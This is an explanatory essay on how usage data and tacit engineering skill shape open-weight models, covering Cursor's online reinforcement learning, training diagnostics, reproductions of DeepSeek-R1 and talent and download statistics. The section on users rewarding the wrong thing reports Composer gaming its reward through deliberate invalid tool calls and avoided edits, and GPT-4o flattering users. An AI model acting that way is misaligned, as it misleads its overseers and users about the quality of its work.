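Developers can apply much of what they learn from usage without changing the model's weights. If the logs show that a model keeps missing the relevant file, a better search index may fix it. The developer can reword an instruction that the model often misreads, or route easy questions to a cheaper model. Repairs to malformed tool calls, like those in Hermes, belong in the harness. These changes take effect immediately and are easy to undo. Training is more useful for judgments that are hard to write as rules.

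A code editor that shows too many wrong suggestions is distracting. Developers can reduce them with a separate filter or by training the completion model itself. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) cites a 2022 analysis which found that GitHub Copilot used a small separate model to decide whether to show a suggestion. This model computed a score from 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained its completion model, Tab, not to make suggestions that would probably be wrong.

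Training can also teach a model to do compaction that the harness would otherwise handle. Cursor's agent model, Composer, writes its own summaries during training, and a summary that leads to a successful result gets the same reward as the rest of the attempt. Cursor found that this caused fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than compaction with a separate prompt.

The difference matters when a better base model comes out. Prompts, search indexes and harness code mostly carry over, though they may need retesting. The developer has to repeat any training on the new weights. The logs and test cases remain usable, so they outlast the model trained on them.

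### Cursor's Tab model

Tab tries to predict a programmer's next change after every keystroke or cursor movement, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025 it handled over 400 million requests a day. Jain explains the reward with a simplified example, in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

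0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only if *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximizes the reward shows only suggestions with at least that chance. The real reward also depends on the length of a suggestion and whether it leads to further ones elsewhere in the code.

The training method requires suggestions from the current version of the model. Once an update changes the weights, the old records show how users responded to suggestions the new version might not make. Cursor therefore had to release each version to users and collect fresh data, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per round. Two hours of traffic is about 33 million requests.

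The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes and the number of opportunities stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed:

0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01

Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before but had to dismiss far fewer. That's an improvement, though Jain doesn't measure whether they finished their work faster.

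### Training Composer on live use

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for the agent. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' reactions into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then runs CursorBench and other tests to catch regressions before releasing the new version. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

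In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error or number of users. The measures also resemble the reactions that Cursor rewards, so they can't show whether the code got better in ways that users didn't notice.

Only a company with many users can detect such small gains. Detecting a 5-point difference takes roughly 770 tasks per version, and a 1-point difference takes 25 times as many, or about 19,200. Cursor can collect that many quickly. A small team that gives its agent 200 tasks a week, half to each version, would need almost four years to detect a 1-point difference, but only about eight weeks to detect a 5-point one. Small teams can therefore still learn from their own use, but only about large improvements.

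### An open checkpoint with private usage data

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026, and users soon found references to Kimi in it. Cursor then confirmed that it had built the model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports, and Cursor's technical report names the same base. Cursor trained K2.5 further on a large collection of text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning in simulated sessions with the same tools as the real editor.

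| Test | Kimi K2.5, in Cursor's harness | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's own figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

Composer 2 gained 25.3 points on CursorBench, Cursor's own test. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it gained 8.6 points in Cursor's harness but scored only 0.7 points above the score Moonshot had published for K2.5. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from fitting the model to Cursor's tools and the kinds of requests its users make. This is useful to Cursor's customers, but outsiders can't check the largest gain because CursorBench is private.

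Usage data helped shape this training, since Cursor chose tasks to reflect what people most often ask its agent to do. But its report doesn't separate the effect of this data from that of more code and computing power. For the next version, Composer 2.5, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data as undisclosed. The case still shows that a company can combine an open checkpoint with private knowledge of its users and compete with leading closed models.

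It also took a lot of money. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports the quarter as a share of pretraining only. Cursor had a reason to play down its reliance on Kimi, but most holders of open weights couldn't afford even a much smaller amount of training. The Decoder also explains that Cursor wanted its own model because it competed with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models.

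Cursor's data has since been used to train a closed model, Grok 4.5, which launched in July according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). Cursor says the model was trained on "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", including records of how developers work with agents. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, at an implied value of $60 billion. The purchase also included a product, its customers and its engineers, so the price is weak evidence of what the data alone is worth. In November, Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reported that Cursor had told two congressional committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, so it evidently regards the open checkpoint as replaceable.

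### When the advantage grows and when it fades

The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright call this kind of improvement data-enabled learning. In "Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage" (2023), they distinguish learning across users from learning within one user's history. If one customer's corrections improve the product for everybody, a firm with more customers can offer a better product, which attracts still more customers and data. If the product adapts to each customer separately, customers have a reason to stay because a rival would have to learn their habits from scratch. Tab's training is an example of learning across users, while an agent that remembers a company's coding conventions is learning within one user's history.

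The advantage also depends on how soon additional data stops helping. In "When Data Creates Competitive Advantage" (2020), Hagiu and Wright note that smart thermostats need only a few days to learn a household's preferences, so a maker with millions of customers gains little over a newcomer. Driver-assistance systems keep benefiting for much longer because rare situations on the road still cause errors. Coding agents probably need little data for some improvements and much more for others. A few thousand users can show that people dislike long explanations, but an unusual combination of programming tools may appear only among millions of sessions.

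Even steady learning doesn't guarantee a lasting lead. Suppose, for illustration, that quality rises by one step with every tenfold increase in data. A firm with 100 million records is then two steps ahead of a rival with 1 million. If each collects another 100 million, the lead shrinks to

log₁₀(200 / 101) ≈ 0.3 steps

The lead compounds only if the better product keeps drawing more new users than its rival and the rival cannot get equivalent data another way.

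How hard that is depends on what the data is used for. A rival could buy old session logs and turn them into tests or training examples. Old logs are of little use for Tab's kind of reinforcement learning, which needs reactions to the current model. That requires a continuing flow of users, which SpaceX obtained by buying the whole company.

A rival can also simulate some of the data. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for Composer 2, although it had plenty of real users. In one method, an agent removes a feature from a codebase with many tests, and the tests then check whether the model has restored it. But Jackson and colleagues note that the person using the agent is much harder to simulate than the computer it runs on. Synthetic tasks can teach a model to write working code, but they are less useful for teaching it when to ask a question or how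 large a change someone will tolerate.

### What holders of open weights can use instead

Public conversation datasets give a general picture of what people ask. WildChat (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) contains one million ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in exchange for letting the researchers collect and share their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) contains another million, with 25 models. Both come from websites that attract people already interested in AI, so they probably include few hospital staff or accountants. The conversations also seldom show whether an answer worked once the user left the page.

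Public records of agent runs show more of the outcome. The published runs from SWE-Bench Pro V2, for example, include test results. But those agents worked from carefully corrected instructions, and no user interrupted them or changed the request. Such records, along with synthetic environments like MiniMax's, can replace much of the usage data for training on well-defined repairs, but they don't show what a particular group of users wants.

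A holder's own logs are the best substitute for that, and they needn't be large. Cursor built CursorBench from its own engineers' sessions, and any organization with a few regular users can do the same. If a hospital saves the model's draft of each report next to the version a doctor signs, every correction gives it a test case and a pair of better and worse answers for preference training. The hospital would first have to remove or protect patients' details, since a model can memorize parts of its training data. It would also have to check that the doctors really read the drafts, because a hurried signature looks the same in the log as real approval.

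Software for a live loop is also available. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's approach, built on the code-completion plug-in Continue. Continue didn't report users' reactions, so RLinf added this feature. Pressing Tab counts as acceptance, while making another edit or waiting 10 seconds counts as rejection. RLinf then updates the model and recommends an A/B test before deployment. The rule is crude, since it records a rejection when a programmer takes 12 seconds to read a long suggestion. Such errors matter less with enough users, but a small team doesn't have that many.

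### Why self-hosted models send nothing back

Usage data goes to whoever runs the service, which may not be the developer of the weights. When Cursor's customers correct a model built on Moonshot's Kimi, for example, the corrections reach Cursor and not Moonshot. A file of weights can't transmit usage data, so if an organization also runs the inference engine and harness on its own machines, its prompts, documents and corrections can stay there. By default, vLLM sends its developers anonymous statistics about hardware and model type, but not the text of requests, and users can turn this off. Keeping the weights on private machines doesn't guarantee privacy, because a harness can still leak information if it calls outside tools or sends data to its vendor.

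Many organizations run their own models for this protection, but it also keeps the model's developer from learning where the model fails. A hundred hospitals could each correct the same mistake without anyone fixing it in the next release. Organizations could pool their corrections, but medical records and company code are the data their owners are least able to share. The developer mostly receives bug reports, public benchmark results and complaints on forums.

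Most developers of open models, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, get some usage data because they also run hosted services. However, people who self-host often do so because their work is unusually sensitive, so they may differ from the customers of those services. The next open release may therefore improve least on sensitive work, even though that is a main reason people need open weights.

### When users reward the wrong thing

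Acceptance is only a rough sign of quality. A user may keep an edit that contains a security hole, or reject a correct one because it looks unfamiliar. When the reward is based on acceptance, training reinforces whatever behavior earns that reward, including ways of avoiding a penalty.

Jackson and colleagues describe how this happened with Composer. Cursor at first discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because Cursor would then discard the example instead of giving it a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Tab's designers wanted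 it to receive zero reward for showing nothing, but a similar neutral outcome let Composer, an agent, avoid hard work.

Flattery is harder to catch because users like it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised poor ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing it within days. In "Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy" (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. The A/B tests looked good because they also measured whether users liked the model. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers. It has since said it will block a release over such concerns even when the A/B results are positive.

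## Tacit knowledge in machine learning engineering

Some expert testers thought GPT-4o felt slightly off, and they had noticed a real fault that OpenAI's measurements missed. Engineers who train and run models rely on the same kind of judgment, and often recognize a problem before they can explain it. People who download a model's weights get the product of this skill, but they also need some of the skill itself to repair the model, adapt it or train their own. Open publication helps them a great deal if they can learn the skill from papers, code and logs; otherwise they have to find people who already have it.

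### The laser that nobody could build from a paper

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from things people know but cannot put into words, such as how to balance on a bicycle. A skilled person relies on many details while concentrating on something else, and Polanyi thought that concentrating on one of those details destroys its meaning.

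Later writers have used the term more broadly. The sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, quoted in Physics Today, also count knowledge that people could write down but haven't. A holder of open weights can get that kind of knowledge from a good manual, but needs a teacher or a lot of practice to learn what nobody can put into words.

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied seven British laboratories that had built or were building the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had visited a working laser, telephoned its builders or taken on someone who knew how to build one.

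Scientists deliberately withheld some of the missing knowledge. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always proves you have done something but never lets anyone else do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which protects a secret well because a newcomer doesn't know what to ask.

More openness would not have been enough, though, because the successful laboratories didn't know which features of their lasers mattered. In an interview with Physics Today, Collins gave the example of the wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode. A circuit diagram shows that the two are connected but not how far apart they are. People who worked from the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire longer and gave it too much inductance (resistance to sudden changes in current) for the laser to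 work. People who had visited another laboratory copied the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, whether or not they understood its purpose.

Written instructions could also be too strict. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which it found impossible. Another laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape by hand, and an American laboratory built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

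Anyone who knows that the length of the wire matters can write it down in one sentence. Much of what the British laboratories needed to know could therefore have been written down, but nobody had yet recognized or published it. A later article on the laser included scale drawings and part numbers, but an American group that set out to follow it still began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. Collins argues that some tacit rules remain in any field, because even solving an equation depends on habits that cannot all be listed.

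### Copying the atomic bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that such skill can die out. If weapons designers stopped working and trained no successors, a later generation would have to partly reinvent the bomb.

Mackenzie and Spinardi's main evidence, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, is how long it took to copy the American bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. Soviet physicists still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the original.

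The Americans themselves had underestimated the engineering. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) describes the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, which provided for 12 theorists, 26 experimentalists and 5 secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but much came from practical tasks that had looked simple, such as making explosives without cracks or bubbles.

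The copying times are weaker evidence than they seem. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, and no description would have saved it that work. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that someone willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

Unlike Fuchs's description, open weights are an exact copy of the finished product, so a holder can run the model without knowing how it was trained. The comparison with lasers and bombs applies better to setting up the model in a new environment, as when Kimi K2's tool calls broke on vLLM, and best to training the next model.

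### Diagnosing a failing run

While a model trains, engineers watch its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. The loss should fall slowly. Sometimes it jumps, and may then recover by itself or keep rising until the run is worthless. Engineers have to decide whether to wait, change a setting or go back to an earlier checkpoint, while hundreds of GPUs are costing money.

Meta published an unusually frank record of such decisions in 2022, when it released its OPT models with the team's logbook. It trained the largest, OPT-175B, on 992 GPUs. Zhang, Roller and colleagues report in *OPT* (2022) that when the loss diverged, lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint let the run recover. Choosing the checkpoint was difficult because the trouble had often begun before it showed in the loss.

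One warning sign came from the 16-bit numbers used in training. The smallest positive number in this format is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a gradient of 10⁻⁸ would round to zero. To prevent this, the software multiplies the loss, and with it every gradient, by a factor *S*, and divides by *S* again later:

10⁻⁸ × 1,024 ≈ 10⁻⁵

If the scaled gradients become too large for the number format, the software lowers the scaling factor *S*. An *S* that keeps falling towards zero therefore means the gradients are growing out of control. Zhang and colleagues noticed that this tended to happen when the loss diverged and the final layer's outputs jumped in size. They picked restart points where *S* was still at least 1 and after which those outputs would shrink. The first condition is easy to check, but the second depends on what happens after the restart, so it takes judgment or another attempt.

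The team also tried a simpler training algorithm, but the model soon stopped improving, so they changed back. Resetting *S* rescued some runs but not others. The finished checkpoint is one set of numbers and contains no record of these attempts.

*Resources* (2024) lists public training logbooks from 2021 to 2023 and recommends them as one of the best ways to learn about instability, but logbooks go out of date. Many newer models train in a 16-bit format with a much wider range, which usually makes the factor *S* unnecessary. The most precise rule in the OPT paper therefore no longer applies to these models, though the habit of looking for a second signal besides the loss still does.

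### A restart after a trillion tokens

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the team training SmolLM3, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, stopped the run after 1 trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens and started again. The loss curve looked fine, but the model was doing worse on benchmarks than the team expected.

The team compared the new model with intermediate checkpoints it had kept from the smaller SmolLM2 and found that the new model was hardly better. The cause was a fault in tensor parallelism, which splits each weight matrix across several GPUs. An error in how the GPUs generated the random starting values had left half of the weights badly initialized.

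The cost of restarting follows from the speed of the run, about 13,750 tokens per second. That must be the figure for one GPU, because at that speed the whole run would otherwise have taken 25 years:

10¹² ÷ 13,750 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 20,200 GPU-hours

At $2 per GPU-hour, the team threw away about $40,000. Continuing would have cost another $400,000 and probably produced a model no better than its predecessor. The decision looks easy only because the team had a good reference to compare with, while an outsider training a first model would have thought the loss curve looked healthy.

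The playbook also explains choices that are visible in the released files but that the files alone don't explain. One setting, which controls how the model represents token positions, is set to 5 million. Hugging Face had tried 10 million, which slightly improved results on long texts but worsened them on some short tasks, including school mathematics. The team also tried adding more books and other long documents, but this brought no improvement. A failed experiment like that leaves no trace in the weights, and someone who doesn't know about it may pay to repeat it.

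People found other faults only by talking to the model. During post-training, for example, informal testing revealed a bug that had deleted all the standing instructions from the training data. Hugging Face can recommend such testing in a sentence, but it can't write down everything an experienced tester would find odd.

### Reproducing DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's release of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 was a good test of how much know-how a paper can convey. The company published the model's weights and described its training recipe, but did not release the training data or training code.

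Researchers quickly reproduced the easiest parts of DeepSeek's work on R1. Within days, a group at Berkeley had trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle for about $30 and seen it learn to check its own attempts. Hugging Face started Open-R1 to reproduce the distillation of R1 into smaller models. By May it had a 7-billion-parameter model that roughly matched DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size on several tests. Building that model took skill in choosing and filtering data, but the reasoning in the data came from R1, so the team didn't need to know how to create it.

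Reinforcement learning at a larger scale was harder. DeepSeek had reported that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 47% on AIME 2024. In March 2025 a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University described what happened when it applied the basic published method to a Qwen model of the same size. The score was 30%. The team then made five changes, one after another:

| Change | AIME 2024 |
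|---|---|
| Published method | 30% |
| Ignore attempts that hit the length limit | 36% |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38% |
| Penalize overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| Give each token equal weight, whatever the length of the answer | 42% |
| Replace problems on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails | 50% |

The last change brought the largest gain. Anyone who knows the advantage formula can work out that the model learns nothing from such problems, but it is easy to overlook how often they occur in a real run.

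The team published all five changes in a short description and a modest amount of code. The knowledge needed to gain the missing 17 points was therefore mostly like the wire in the laser, in that people could write it down once they had found it. Finding it took a well-equipped team about two months. DeepSeek may have used different solutions, but its paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

The match was also limited to mathematics and to a model less than a twentieth of R1's size. In later experiments, one of Qwen's mathematics models improved greatly even with random rewards, so a gain on a Qwen model is only weak evidence that a recipe would work on other models. None of these projects repeated the pretraining of R1's base model, where faults like SmolLM3's would cost far more.

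### Can an AI agent work from the text alone?

If AI agents could turn papers into working experiments, small teams would need less experience of their own. OpenAI's PaperBench, released in April 2025, tested agents on this task using 20 machine learning papers. Agents had to write all the code without seeing the original, and the best one earned 21% of the available marks. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for machine learning PhDs reached 41% after 48 hours, so they also found the text hard to work from.

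Even this was easier than working from the paper alone. The papers' authors helped write the marking scheme, and the agents received additional notes that clarified the text. Somebody had therefore already asked the authors some of the questions that the laser builders had to ask by telephone.

Agents have improved greatly since then, so these scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. A more recent case suggests that agents can still fail through poor judgment when they have all the information they need. In the Singularity-Bench run, MiniMax M3 had the data, the tools and a standard method, but it trained on recordings that included failed attempts, which an experienced engineer would probably have removed first.

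### What harness builders write down

People who build harnesses publish more of their working knowledge than people who train large models, partly because much of it is text. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) examines 246 open-source repositories and 57 publications on harnesses for software development. The repositories contain complete agents, collections of skills and instructions that anyone can copy. Five of the most popular had collected over 100,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, within about eight months of their first commit.

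Stars don't show whether any of this works, and Zaninotto found almost no proper measurement. The exception he gives is a test of one model in eight harnesses on the same 25 tasks, where the success rate ranged from 68% to 88%. In whole tasks, that is 17 against 22. The 95% margin of error on the difference, treating the two sets of results as independent, is

1.96 × √((0.68 × 0.32 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 25) ≈ 22 points

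which is larger than the gap itself. Using the same tasks makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but picking the best and worst of eight harnesses exaggerates the difference. Zaninotto's verdict is a little harsh, since Hu and colleagues and Dan and colleagues ran larger controlled experiments, but those cover only a few harnesses.

A newcomer can therefore copy hundreds of instructions without knowing which ones matter. Some may be as unnecessary as the precisely machined electrodes, and waste effort or tokens. The newcomer can at least check this easily by deleting an instruction and rerunning the tests.

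### Where the barrier falls and where it moves

Published code can let people benefit from skill they don't have. A team that starts from a proven architecture and its settings benefits from years of other people's mistakes, much as visitors to a laser laboratory benefited from copying the frame. Moonshot, for example, based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3's architecture. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could now pretrain a model like Llama 3.

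The same is happening in post-training. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* reports that one researcher with a single server reproduced its main stages within weeks, using an open recipe inspired mainly by SmolLM3's. This is the company's own account, and repeating the stages is easier than matching the best results. Courses also help. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) draws on its own large runs to teach supercomputing staff who are new to language models what to do and what to avoid. AI assistants can give similar advice on demand, though presumably they are most reliable on problems that many people have written about.

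Engineers also automate some skills. Hardware failures forced the OPT team to restart training by hand at least 35 times in two months, in addition to an estimated 70 or more automatic restarts. Two years later, Meta trained Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, but automation handled about 99% of them.

Larger systems then bring the problem back in a new form. Llama 3's record works out at one interruption for every

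16,000 × 54 ÷ 419 ≈ 2,060 GPU-days

At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 30 minutes. If saving a checkpoint and restarting took 15 minutes, half the time would be lost, so engineers would need better methods than the ones that worked for Llama 3. The few organizations with clusters of that size will develop those methods first, and they have little reason to publish them quickly.

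Practice is the hardest part to replace. Hugging Face says successful teams stand out by how quickly they can train, learn and train again, and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. A full run of SmolLM3's size takes about 222,000 GPU-hours, or $444,000 at $2 per hour, so four a year would cost almost $1.8 million for a model with only 3 billion parameters. Small experiments cost much less, but Hugging Face discovered SmolLM3's initialization fault only in the full run. People learning to build harnesses or adapt small models can afford many mistakes, but those who get to practice training large models are mostly people whose employers already own the hardware.

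## Where the engineers are and where open models are used

If the hardest skills come from practice on expensive machines, it matters where the people with that practice live, because someone who holds open weights may need to hire or at least learn from one of them. Available counts mostly cover researchers, since papers list names and employers but running a serving cluster well leaves no public record.

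### Where researchers train and work

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* follows top-tier AI researchers, identified by their papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, from their first degree to their current job. In its 2023 update, the United States was still the leading place for them to work, though many had trained elsewhere. *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, a website billed as version 3.0 of the study, reports that 38% of the NeurIPS 2024 authors it analysed took their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. The website's connection to MacroPolo is unclear, so this figure should be treated with some caution.

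In *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. They could establish affiliations for 271 of them, of whom 145, or 53.5%, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had worked or studied in the United States, and most of these are now in China. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, the 2025 edition of the study, reports that 63% of the contributors with US ties had spent just one year in the United States.

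The 2026 AI Index, Stanford's yearly survey of the field, uses a wider net. It counts "authors and inventors", people who publish AI papers or file patents. Stanford HAI, the institute behind the index, puts Switzerland and Singapore first, with about 110 per 100,000 inhabitants, and Italy last among the countries shown, with 22. Rates per head favour small countries. Italy has about 59 million people and Switzerland about 9 million, so in absolute numbers Italy is ahead:

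Italy: 59,000,000 × 22.4 / 100,000 ≈ 13,200

Switzerland: 9,000,000 × 110 / 100,000 ≈ 9,900

India ranks second in the world by total number, ThePrint reports. The United States still gains more of these people from abroad than any other country shown, but The Next Web (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017.

None of these counts shows who can keep a large model running. Someone who has published a new training algorithm may never have run a server for paying customers, and many people who run such servers never publish. The DeepSeek study probably comes closest, since company papers of this kind often credit engineers as well as researchers.

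### Counting engineers

Contributions to the software itself are a better measure of where the engineers are. *Open Source LLM Development Landscape 2.0* (2025), from Ant Open Source, the open-source arm of the Chinese company Ant Group, covers more than 170 projects on GitHub, including PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang. The United States accounted for 37.4% of contributions, China for 18.7% and Germany for 6.5%.

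Only about a third of the roughly 360,000 accounts gave a location that Ant could identify. Ant counted people who reported a bug as well as those who wrote code. It also pooled the projects, so the shares for vLLM or PyTorch alone could be quite different.

American and Chinese developers made more than 60% of the contributions to infrastructure, such as serving engines, but only 46% of those to agent software. One likely reason is that testing a change to a serving engine often takes data-centre GPUs, while anyone with a laptop and access to a hosted model can work on a harness.

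Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a broader count, covering AI projects on GitHub with at least 10 stars. The US share fell from nearly 80% in 2011 to 31.7% in 2025, when Europe had 24.5%, China 11.0% and India 5.2%. These projects include a lot of hobby work. The count also excludes Gitee and GitCode, which many Chinese developers use instead of GitHub, so it probably understates China's share.

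### What a download counts

Most of the data on uptake comes from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Any request for a model's files can count as a download there, whether a person or a program makes it. vLLM's automatic tests, for example, keep fetching OPT-125M, a tiny relative of OPT-175B that hardly anyone uses. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a small embedding model (one that turns text into lists of numbers, for instance for search) with 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. That works out at

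1,550,000,000 ÷ (212 days × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 85 per second

Only 5,156 people had marked the model as one they liked.

Other distortions make uptake look smaller. A company can download a model once and serve thousands of employees from its own copy. Cloud services keep copies too, and some users get their files from other sites, such as China's ModelScope. People who use a model through a host download nothing.

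In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) made the most careful attempt to clean up the download counts. They used Hugging Face's internal logs to count one download per user per day, and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. Their main figures also exclude downloads of any model more than a year old, because automatic requests tend to dominate by then.

Even so, estimates of China's share of downloads depend heavily on the method. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives a much higher figure from the same project than the paper's own table does. Hugging Face (2026) gives a similar figure to The Decoder's, and *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives an even higher one, based on about 1,500 leading language models.

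| Source | What it covers | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | models created from August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| The Decoder | popular new models, 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Hugging Face | all models, year to March 2026 | 41% | not given |
| Lambert and Brand | leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

Much of the difference comes from how downloads are credited. In the first row, more than half of the downloads belong to individuals and online groups, many of whom repackage other people's models. If a volunteer compresses a Qwen model and uploads the result, its downloads count for the volunteer. Longpre and colleagues also have a method that credits the developer of the original model. The Decoder's figures probably use it, since the share of individual users drops from 33.8% to 13.9%. The Decoder's figures must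 also come from less strictly filtered data, because they imply about 6 billion downloads, while the paper's whole dataset since 2020 has 2.2 billion. Lambert and Brand track only models from established developers, so their data excludes volunteers.

All four rows refer to the country where a model's developer is based. They don't show where the people who download it live, so a student in Nairobi who downloads Qwen adds to China's share.

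Chinese developers account for 56% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked but only 18.7% of the contributions to the surrounding software. For the United States, the two shares are about equal. Someone who runs Qwen in vLLM is therefore using Chinese weights with software that Americans have probably contributed the most to.

### Small models on private machines, large ones on hosts

Alibaba's Qwen leads in downloads, with 942 million by March 2026 in Lambert and Brand's count, compared with 476 million for Meta's Llama. Fortune (2026) reports more than 3 billion for Qwen in six months, which is hard to reconcile with the 154 million Lambert and Brand found for February. Their list leaves out embedding models and many minor releases, which may explain some of the gap.

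Most of this lead comes from small models. Six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had as many downloads in February as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI, NVIDIA and Moonshot. About three-quarters of downloads across all the models tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

The ranking changes when it is based on text processed through OpenRouter. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31% of the open-model tokens there and Xiaomi 27%. Chinese models lead on OpenRouter as well as in downloads, but the ranking of individual companies differs, so Lambert and Brand's argument that all the usage data agree with the downloads holds only for countries. The simplest explanation is that people download models that fit on their own machines and pay a host for those that don't. OpenRouter's data have their own bias, however, because its customers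 mostly come for models they can't easily get elsewhere.

The number of derivatives, meaning fine-tuned or otherwise adapted versions that users upload, is the best public sign that people are changing models and not just running them. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's August 2026 report, gives a total of 151,448 derivatives for Qwen, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. Some are only compressed copies, which take little skill to make. Lambert and Brand exclude the common formats for such copies and any model with five downloads or fewer, and still find that Qwen accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February. These numbers don't include private adaptations, such as a hospital's.

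### High use with few specialists

Microsoft measures where AI users live. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used any generative AI product, open or closed, from data that Microsoft's own software sends back. It then adjusts for differences in devices and internet access. Set beside the AI Index, its figures suggest that use has little to do with how many specialists a country has:

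| Country | AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, 2025 | People who used generative AI, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | about 110 | 63.4% |
| Switzerland | about 110 | 37.8% |
| Italy | 22 | 30.2% |

Basic access seems to matter more. In the richer countries that Microsoft calls the Global North, 27.5% of working-age people used AI, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. But internet access is 90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South. Among people who are online, the shares are roughly 31% and 23%, a smaller gap.

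DeepSeek has done well in places that few would call centres of AI research. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) puts its market share at 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba, and Republic World (2026) lists Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger at 11 to 14%. The numbers of people involved are small. If AI use in one of these African countries matched the average for the Global South at the time, a 14% share would mean

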